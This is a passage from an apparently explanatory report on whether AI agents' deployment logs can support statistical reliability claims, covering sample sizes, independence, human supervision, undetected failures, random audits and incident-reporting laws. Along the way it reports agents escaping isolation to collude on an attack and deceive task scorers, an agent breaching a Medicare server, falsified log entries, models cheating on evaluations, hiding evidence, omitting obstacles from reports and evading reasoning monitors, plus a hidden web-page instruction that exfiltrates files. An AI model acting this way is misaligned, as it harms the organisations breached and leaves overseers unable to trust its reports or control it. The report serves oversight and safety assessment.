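The most obvious objection is that the initial 90% is only somebody's opinion. In their 2026 study of driving monitors, Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the figure on independent tests, the quality of development and experience with comparable systems. They also recommend formal methods for questioning experts, which American nuclear risk assessors have used where data were scarce. These methods make the experts' judgement easier to examine but don't guarantee that it is correct.

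Rushby and colleagues propose checking such judgements against history. They would ask certifiers how many of 100 approved systems might ever fail because of a particular kind of mistake, and count how many systems in service have never had such a failure. This may require a lot of history. Under the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), which assumes a uniform prior, a development method would need a record of 98 successful projects and no unsuccessful ones to justify a P of 0.99.

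An assessor can also repeat the calculation with several defensible priors. If the required operating time barely changes, the choice among them doesn't matter. In the controller example, it ranges from six months to more than three years, so the assessor would have to settle which prior to use before relying on the shorter figure.

The statistical model may also be wrong. The method is conservative only with respect to priors that fit the stated beliefs, and it still assumes a constant failure probability and independent demands. Salako and Muhammad repeat the analysis with a model that allows dependence, which can reduce the guaranteed confidence considerably. A well-supported belief that the software is fault-free limits this reduction, because software with no faults does not fail even when its demands are closely related.

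Finally, renewing confidence period by period exposes the public to a product before its operating record can show that it is safe. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) illustrated the consequences by supposing that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger on an early flight of a new type would then face a risk of about 10⁻³, roughly 10,000 times the risk on a good type.

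This risk falls quickly if the bad types are that dangerous. After 1,000 flights without an accident, it is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. But if the bad types have an accident probability of 10⁻⁴ per flight, the risk starts at 10⁻⁵ and is still about 9 × 10⁻⁶ after the same 1,000 flights. A short trial can therefore reveal a terrible design but not a moderately unsafe one. Keeping the early fleet small reduces the number of people exposed, but it does not make each flight safer.

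## Do the deployment logs of AI agents meet the conditions?

An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as code, files and web services. Developers often keep a deployment log, which is the stored record of an agent's tasks, actions, approvals and results in real use. Suppose a log contains a million tasks and no recorded serious failure. The formula for a clean record gives a 95% upper bound of

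3.0 / 1,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ serious failures per task

An agent may work all day, so IEC's hourly figures apply rather than its per-demand figures. If each task takes six minutes, a million failure-free tasks add up to 100,000 hours. The bound is then 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The same tasks would exceed the 300,000 failure-free demands that IEC's table requires for SIL 4 if they were counted as demands.

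Both calculations also rely on the usual statistical assumptions, and an agent's log can breach every one of them.

### What the logs contain

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses two kinds of log. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the interface through which customers' own programs use Claude. The second consists of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

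In the Claude Code log, Anthropic can follow a whole session, including the user's approvals and interruptions. In the log of customers' agents, it sees each call and its context but cannot reliably link calls into sessions. It also cannot tell from this log whether a financial trade went through, or whether a call came from real work or a test.

Claude itself classified the calls because privacy rules kept staff from inspecting them. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude often overestimated human involvement, so the true shares are probably lower. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The study measured how people use agents and how risky the actions were, but it did not count failures, so nobody can calculate a failure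 rate from it.

### What is the item?

An agent has many more parts that can change than a valve controller, which has a model number and a firmware version. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for claims about an agent's reliability. The working draft defines the item as the whole deployment: the model and its version, the software that runs it, the tools, the access rights, the operating environment and the responsible owner. An agent with read-only access in a test environment is therefore a different item from the same product with access to live accounts.

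Under this proposal, a claim normally lapses if the agent moves to a new field of use, gains a more consequential type of action, loses a critical control or receives a new model that could behave differently. Suppose the million tasks were spread evenly over ten months and the operator changed the model or the tools every month. The current deployment then has at most 100,000 tasks, so its bound is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per task.

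The draft's two worked examples expire after a month even if nothing changes. To reach a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in that time, a deployment would have to complete about a million tasks, or 33,000 a day. Few single deployments are likely to complete that many. Hsu and colleagues report that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written, human-reviewed code changes each week. At 1,300 a week, reaching a million would take nearly 15 years.

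The operator may not control the changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a model that another company can update without notice. An operator in this position cannot freeze the configuration it has assessed.

Researchers had already met this problem with simpler machine-learning components. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) compares five ways to bring such components into line with safety standards. Its proven-in-use option requires exactly the same program file and processor chip, and a long record, for example a year or more. The paper rates this option as cheap and easy, but gives it the worst possible score for work after retraining, with the comment "relearning is not allowed". Engineers who change conventional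 firmware can often work out which functions the change affects. According to the paper, they cannot do this in any detail for a retrained model, so they have to validate the whole system again.

An operator can at least find out how much of its log applies to the current version. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends that each run's record identify the model, the tool definitions and the controls in force at the time. With these identifiers, an assessor could sort the million tasks by configuration and count only those that match the current version.

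### What is one demand?

A log can produce very different numbers depending on what the assessor counts. Suppose an average task takes 50 tool calls and an average session contains 20 tasks:

| Unit | Number in the log | 95% bound per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 50 million | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Task | 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Session | 50,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

A developer who quotes the first figure has no more evidence than one who quotes the last. The formula also requires independent trials, but each tool call within a task depends on the results of earlier ones. For the operating system proposed for SIL 3, the only plausible trial was a complete run from start-up to shut-down. The equivalent for an agent is everything between one clean start and the next. That might be a task if the agent keeps nothing afterwards, or a session if it keeps the conversation, but an agent with permanent memory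 may never have another clean start.

Many entries in a log also give the agent no opportunity to do serious harm. In a sample like Anthropic's, where 0.8% of actions are irreversible, about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls would be irreversible. Even if none of them caused harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of harm would be 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ per irreversible action. The other 990,000 calls don't test how the agent handles irreversible actions, just as the hours a shutdown valve spends open don't test whether it will close when needed.

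### Are the runs independent?

Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a company allows it to delete old customer files, and saves this as a note for later tasks. Every task that reads the note may then fail in the same way, and shared files can spread the mistake to other agents. Hsu and colleagues warn that when a company creates many agents on one platform, a single template with excessive access rights would put the same fault into all of them at once.

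An incident in July 2026 showed how much an agent's behaviour can depend on other agents. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep each one isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

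METR, which evaluates AI systems, traced the attack to joint efforts to deceive the software that scored the agents' tasks. Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Together, the agents did things that none could have done alone, so tests of single agents would not have revealed the full danger. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than 1,000 very long transcripts. Their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that agents had falsified, always on a small scale.

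The effect on the million-task calculation is large. Suppose a developer had previously run 50 batches of 20,000 agents without an incident, or a million runs in all. If the runs were independent, the 95% bound would be 3 × 10⁻⁶ per run. If agents in a batch can influence one another, the record contains only 50 independent trials, and the bound on the chance of an incident is about 6% per batch. An incident that draws in 700 agents would then give an average of up to

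0.06 × 700 / 20,000 = 2.1 × 10⁻³ failures per run

This is 700 times the bound for independent runs.

The incident happened during a test in which the agents' job was to break into software, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary office agents would do something similar. It is much better evidence about isolation, because OpenAI had intended the runs to be separate and they were not. An assessor should therefore ask for tests of the isolation, including every service the agents share.

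### Is the operational profile stable?

Users choose an agent's tasks, and both the users and their choices change quickly. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat, perhaps because new users arrived and people returned from holiday to more tightly defined work.

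A million stretches of work would therefore include only about 1,000 of the longest kind. If none of those had a serious failure, the bound for them alone would be 3 × 10⁻³. The same applies to a new field of use. If a new customer wants the agent only for finance, and 2% of the million tasks were in finance, the relevant record contains 20,000 tasks and the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, 50 times higher than the original.

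Agents also work in environments that change unpredictably, even during a session, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. For example, a website's layout may change, or a colleague may edit a file while the agent is using it.

Hostile users are a harder problem because they look for inputs that make an agent fail. Suppose a hidden instruction in a web page always makes an agent send private files to a stranger, and none of the million logged tasks involved such a page. If attackers discover the instruction and place it where one task in 1,000 will encounter it, the failure rate rises to 10⁻³ per task, more than 300 times the bound, although the agent has not changed. Ladkin and Littlewood's maintenance mode had the same weakness, but an attacker had to know a secret combination to exploit it, whereas anyone who can email an agent can try instructions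 on it.

A clean log can therefore support at most a claim about ordinary use. Resistance to attack needs separate evidence, such as strict limits on what the agent can do or attempts by testers to break it.

### Credit for the agent or for the agent and its supervisor?

Many agents ask a person to approve their actions. Suppose an agent proposes a seriously harmful action in one task out of 10,000, and its supervisor stops 99% of these actions. Together they fail on average once in a million tasks, so they have about a 37% chance of completing a million tasks without a serious failure. If the operator then removes the approval step because of this record, the operator can expect about 100 serious failures in the next million tasks.

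The supervisor has masked the agent's failures, as the hardware interlocks did on the Therac-20. If an assessor knew that the supervisor stopped exactly 99%, the clean record would give a bound for the agent alone of

3.0 / (0.01 × 1,000,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁴ per task

Counting the agent's rejected proposals directly is better if the log contains them and someone has checked which were dangerous.

Crediting the agent and its supervisor together is reasonable if they will keep working together in the same way. But supervision changes as users gain experience. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

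Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be good supervision for code, which users can test and correct before release, but it is less useful for an email that has already gone to a customer. A log that mixes both styles of supervision does not show how safe either one is.

Approval can also be a formality. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals. If the log shows that people accept almost everything automatically, the deployment should be classed as one without step-by-step approval, whatever its settings. They also describe a test in which the operator occasionally inserts a wrong but harmless proposal, blocks it from taking effect and records whether the reviewer notices. A reviewer who catches all of 60 such proposals has, with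 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 95% for errors of that kind, though real errors may be harder to spot.

The log should also show what the person approved. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's log contains a user's confirmation for an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation alone does not show that anyone authorised that particular email.

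### The case for some credit

One advantage of agent logs over the service reports and warranty claims that manufacturers usually have is volume. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people over roughly half a year. Even after an assessor discards most of a popular product's sessions, enough can remain to support modest claims.

The records can also be far more detailed, listing each action, what the agent sent to the tool and what the tool returned. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that test scores show only what an agent achieved, and that logs are needed to see how and why. An assessor could use the same detail to find out how often each tool ran and in what circumstances.

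European law will make basic records more common. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events. According to Zhao, the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. But the act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a log that complies may still be inadequate for operating-history credit.

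Developers can partly address the problem of frequent updates by replaying recorded tasks on each new version before release, in a copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm. If the new version completes 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of serious failure is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per task of that kind. Repeating a single task is also informative, because an agent's output can vary from run to run.

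Replay becomes less faithful once the new version acts differently from the old one. If the old agent searched for a file and the new one asks a colleague for it by email, the log contains no reply from the colleague, so the developer has to simulate one. Somebody also has to check the results, which raises the test oracle problem again. An agent that can recognise a test may also behave differently in real use, and Hsu and colleagues list this possibility among their open research questions.

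The best candidates for credit are agents that have narrow tasks and start each one with no memory of the last. One of the draft's examples is an agent that examines bank alerts about possible financial crime. It can read case data, draft a summary and recommend a decision, but it cannot close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. It handles only two patterns of suspicious behaviour, and an analyst approves each decision. If the bank clears the agent's memory after every alert and keeps the model fixed, each alert counts as one demand, much as each rise in pressure is one demand on a shutdown function that resets.

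At 2,000 alerts a day, such an agent would need a day and a half to collect the 3,000 clean demands for a bound of 10⁻³. A full month of clean demands would support a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵. An assessor could compare these figures with a target for, say, invented facts in the summaries, provided that someone checked each summary against the case data. The profile would still need monitoring, because criminals change their methods to avoid detection. The bank's access controls prevent the agent from freezing an account, and engineers can test these controls without the log because they are ordinary software.

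### Operational evidence in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues include operational and field data among seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, along with expert judgement and formal methods.

Several recent proposals describe how to use such data after release. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. The review recommends feeding near misses and unusual behaviour back into the risk assessment, and specifying the model versions, uses and capability levels for which the safety case is valid. It criticises the original safety case for describing its tests in detail without linking them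 to specific safety requirements or confidence targets. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, also collects evidence from live operation, simulated attacks and occasions when a fallback took over.

These proposals use operating data to keep an existing argument up to date, not to replace other evidence. This use suits today's agents better than operating-history credit does, because a log can reveal a problem even when it is too short, or its tasks too varied, to estimate a failure rate. For example, one serious failure in a million varied tasks is a good reason to investigate, even though a million tasks without one may show little about the next version.

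*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that an agent can be consistent and still pursue goals that conflict with what its user intended, and that a good reliability score could encourage premature deployment if people treat it as sufficient. A long log with no recorded failures could have the same effect.

The table below applies the conditions to two agents. The bank's alert agent has fixed software and starts fresh for every alert. The other is a general agent that chooses among many tools, keeps a memory and accepts any task. "Achievable" means the operator could meet the condition with extra work.

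| Condition | Narrow agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| The item stays the same | Achievable: fix the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and log their versions | Unmet: parts change often, sometimes without the operator's knowledge |
| One demand has a clear definition | Met: one alert | Achievable: one session, if the agent resets afterwards |
| Runs are independent | Achievable: clear the memory and test the isolation | Unmet: memory, files and other agents link the runs |
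| The operational profile is stable | Achievable for ordinary alerts, with monitoring | Unmet: users choose the tasks, and some are hostile |
| Supervision is the same or counted separately | Achievable: log rejections and test the reviewers | Unmet: it varies between users and changes with experience |
| The log contains every serious failure | Achievable: check results against separate records | Unmet: many results have no independent check |
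| There are enough demands | Met for modest targets such as 10⁻³ | Unmet: the total is large, but few tasks share a version and a type of use |

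## Which agent failures do deployment records miss?

A log can contain every action an agent took and still leave out failures, because someone has to recognise a failure before anyone can count it. Some failures go unnoticed. For example, an agent might copy figures from the wrong year into a report that every reader assumes is right. People notice other failures but don't report them, as when a programmer corrects an agent's mistake and carries on working. Latent faults are also missed if they haven't yet done any harm when the assessor counts failures. An agent might write a program that works well until two customers have the same name, and then sends one customer's documents to the other.

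Better checking can reveal unnoticed failures, and reporting rules can reduce the number that go unreported. To find latent faults, someone has to inspect the agent's work closely or wait until the faults cause failures.

### How long discovery can take

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without an account or password. It read some of the server's program files and settings, and retrieved both public and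 non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The dates below are Australian. In the United States it was still 18 June when the breach happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
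| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing earlier training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If an assessor had asked on 1 August for a list of known failures, the list would have omitted this breach, although OpenAI already had the data.

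The Australian government's systems had also missed the breach, and its investigation would cover why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

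In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest breach therefore became public at least three months after it happened, though the disclosure date does not show when Anthropic found out.

Like the Hugging Face attack, these breaches happened during tests or training, so they are better evidence about detection delays than about how often agents fail in customers' everyday work. Both companies build their own models and have large security teams, so an ordinary business using an agent would probably find such a failure harder to spot.

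Monitoring can make discovery much faster. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its training tests in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this enabled the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. One quick discovery does not show what share of breaches the alarm catches, because the alarm does not record the ones it misses.

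OpenAI is also searching older records, back to November 2025. According to Information Age, the review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. By the October hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. It expected the review to take months, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Until the review ends, the number of known failures for June 2026 can still rise. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that have happened but haven't been reported, and they add an estimate of those claims to their accounts. An assessor could similarly add an estimate of undiscovered failures to the latest months of an agent's record.

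### Failures that somebody noticed

People at OpenAI saw some of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A record that included only stopped tests would have left out this test.

Outsiders sometimes find a failure first. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so the posts were easy to spot once somebody looked. They would have been much harder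 to find on a busy site. Later that month, Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026) described further undisclosed attacks that researchers had found, including one on the University of New Mexico.

The number of incidents also depends on who is counting and why. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy from 16 September, came with six reports on concerning behaviour over the previous six months. In November, California sued the company and cited 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The 80 are allegations, and one report may cover many events, so the figures do not contradict each other. But an assessor who used either number, or the 100 notified organisations, as a failure count would be relying on a figure produced for another purpose.

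### Faults that take months to cause harm

Latent faults affect the newest part of a record most. Suppose an agent writes code, and each serious defect takes an average of 12 months to cause harm, with the same chance of doing so in any month. The share of defects that have caused harm after *a* months is then

1 − e<sup>−a/12</sup>

If the agent completed its million tasks evenly over ten months, only 32% of the serious defects would have shown themselves by the end. For tasks from the last month, the share would be 4%. With no recorded failures, the 95% bounds are:

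| Record | Bound if harm is immediate | Share of defects that have caused harm | Bound with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 tasks | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 32% | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Last month's 100,000 tasks | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Last month's tasks, six months later | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 42% | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

This is a problem for operators who change their agent every month, because only the most recent tasks count towards the current version, and defects in those tasks have had the least time to appear. Waiting six months would help, but the operator would be using a different version by then.

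The calculation also assumes that someone traces each harmful defect back to the agent. After a year, several people and other agents may have edited the same code. To count these failures, an operator needs a record of which task produced each line of code.

### Actions and outcomes

A log of an agent's actions usually records what the agent sent to each tool and what came back. If the agent sends an email, the mail server confirms that it accepted the message, but not that the message went to the right person or that its contents were true. A payment system may also confirm a transfer to the wrong account. The evidence of such failures is outside the log, such as in a customer's complaint or next month's accounts.

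In the Medicare case, the agent asked for data and the server supplied them, so a program that checked only whether each request worked would have recorded a success. To recognise the failure, someone had to know that the data were not public and that the agent had no permission to use that route. A permitted request on another server could have produced the same log entry.

The agent's own reports do not solve the problem of missed failures. If an agent misunderstands its instructions, the same misunderstanding will probably lead it to report that it followed them. Suppose an agent reports success after 95% of the tasks it does well and 90% of those it does badly. A report of success then multiplies the odds that the task went well by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If 10% of all tasks go badly, about 9.5% of those reported as successes still went badly.

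Agents can also leave things they know out of their reports. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes safety documentation in which OpenAI found those two models more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. An assessor should therefore compare an agent's report with something the agent did not write, such as a bank statement, the recipient's copy of a message or a test the agent could not see or change.

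### One set of runs with three different scores

People may disagree about whether an event was a failure even when they have complete evidence of what happened. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

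METR found more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same type of agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

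| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. The first treatment is its standard method. Leaving the runs out made the interval so wide because it removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

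The number of failures in an operating history depends on what counts as a failure. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks and takes a forbidden shortcut in 50 of them, the developer could report no failures or 50. The shortcuts may have harmed nobody, but they could break a safety rule in another setting. For a safety claim, it seems right to count any breach of the agent's permissions as a failure, even if the result was correct. The developer and the assessor should agree on the definition before they look at the log, just as a car maker should define observable incidents before it searches its warranty data.

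### What share of failures do checks catch?

Suppose people and monitoring software catch only 10% of an agent's serious failures. After the correction for missed failures, a million tasks with none recorded give a bound of

3.0 / (0.1 × 1,000,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per task

instead of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Over the next ten million tasks, the agent could cause an average of up to 300 serious failures, compared with 30 if the checks caught everything.

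A detection rate of 10% is only an illustration, and the real rate cannot be calculated from a monitor's alarms alone. AI News describes how OpenAI uses its GPT-5.4 model to review the work of its internal coding agents, partly to learn how often they misbehave. Many such behaviours appear only in long sessions with realistic tools, so reviewing real work can find problems that ordinary tests miss. But if the monitor flags 20 sessions, there may have been 20 bad sessions or 2,000, because the count leaves out any the monitor missed.

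An operator can measure the detection rate with planted errors, as in the test of reviewers that Hsu and colleagues describe. If the usual checks find ten of 100 planted errors, the best estimate is 10%, but with 97.5% confidence the operator can claim only that the rate is at least 4.9%. Combining this with a 97.5% bound on recorded failures gives

3.69 / (0.049 × 1,000,000) = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ per task

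or an average of up to 750 serious failures in ten million tasks.

Reviewers who catch planted errors such as invented figures may still miss an agent that used a password it was not supposed to have. The detection rate can also change with the model. Documentation quoted by thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Operators should therefore measure the rate again when they upgrade the agent.

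The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A drop in recorded failures is therefore evidence of improvement only if the detection rate has not dropped as well.

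A company can search its logs for failures, find none, and still have missed some. KBC reports that Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches like OpenAI's of Australian government websites and found none. If there were *k* such breaches and the search had an independent chance *d* of finding each one, it would miss them all with probability (1 − d)<sup>k</sup>. A search that finds 90% of breaches would have a 1% chance of missing both if there were two. A search that finds 10% would have about a 5% chance of missing all of them if there were 28. To judge the result, an assessor would need to know how well the search worked on known breaches, as well as how many transcripts it covered.

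### Random audits

An operator can choose tasks at random and check each one thoroughly, rather than rely on alarms and complaints. For a task that involved a payment, the auditor would check the permissions, the invoice and the bank record. Because the choice is random, the audited tasks represent the whole log, including failures that nobody noticed at the time.

An audit can also be used to estimate the monitor's detection rate. Suppose auditors check 3,000 tasks and find six serious failures, two of which the monitor had flagged. The estimated failure rate is then 2 × 10⁻³, and the estimated detection rate is one third. Both estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only six failures.

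If auditors check 3,000 of the million tasks in a log and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0/3,000, or 10⁻³ per task. The other 997,000 tasks do not lower this bound, because nobody has checked them. If each check takes 20 minutes, auditing 3,000 tasks takes 1,000 hours. To lower the bound to 3 × 10⁻⁶, auditors would have to check all million tasks, which would take one full-time person about 200 years.

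The operator can get a lower bound by auditing only tasks that could cause serious harm. Suppose only 8,000 of the million tasks include an irreversible action, and serious failures can occur only in those. If auditors check 3,000 of the 8,000 at random and find no failures, the bound on the failure rate for these tasks is 10⁻³. Since they make up 0.8% of the total, the bound for all tasks is 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 125 times lower than before for the same amount of work.

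This depends on sorting the tasks correctly. The Medicare agent mostly read files, and an automatic sorter could easily label that work harmless, so some audits should cover tasks labelled harmless too. Auditors also miss failures. If they recognise only 80% of the failures in the tasks they check, the bound from 3,000 clean audits rises from 10⁻³ to 1.25 × 10⁻³. An audit on the day after a task will miss most latent faults, so some checks should take place months later.

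Adversarial audits, in which testers or other AI agents deliberately try to make a model misbehave, are a good way to find dangerous weaknesses. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on an OpenAI article from December 2026, notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. They do not show how often the problems occur in real use, so they should not go into the formula for a clean record.

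### Legal duties to report incidents

Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but legislators did not design them to produce failure rates:

| Law | Incidents it covers | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after the provider becomes aware, and less for the gravest cases |
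| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with the most advanced models, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents with the most advanced models | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred |

The EU act's logging requirement and its main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A separate article requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to track and report serious incidents.

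All these deadlines start when the company finds out about a failure, so they don't apply to failures that nobody notices. If the Medicare breach had been reportable, a 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day limit on 27 August. Either limit would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal note and its email, but not the 54 days before the note.

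The breach would probably not have met the European or Californian definitions anyway, because it injured nobody and apparently exposed no personal data. These thresholds make sense for a regulator that wants to hear about the worst events quickly. They are less suitable for an operating history because they exclude minor failures and near misses, which are more common and provide earlier evidence about an agent.

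Australia plans to go further by requiring companies that develop the most advanced models to notify the government rapidly of incidents and allow independent evaluation, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government has also accepted a recommendation to make reporting of misaligned behaviour mandatory, whereas Xinhua reports only that the government should *consider* such a duty. Information Age expects the legislation in 2027, so the details may still change.

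Independent evaluators could find failures that companies miss or prefer not to publish, but they also need to be free to report them. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

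A failure record for operating-history credit would need much more than any of these laws requires. It would have to include the number of tasks of each kind the agent performed, because without it a regulator couldn't distinguish ten incidents in 1,000 tasks from ten in a billion. For each failure, it would also need the agent's version, the dates the failure occurred and was discovered, and how it was discovered. The dates would show how quickly failures usually come to light, and the method of discovery would show whether the operator's own checks caught them or an outsider complained.
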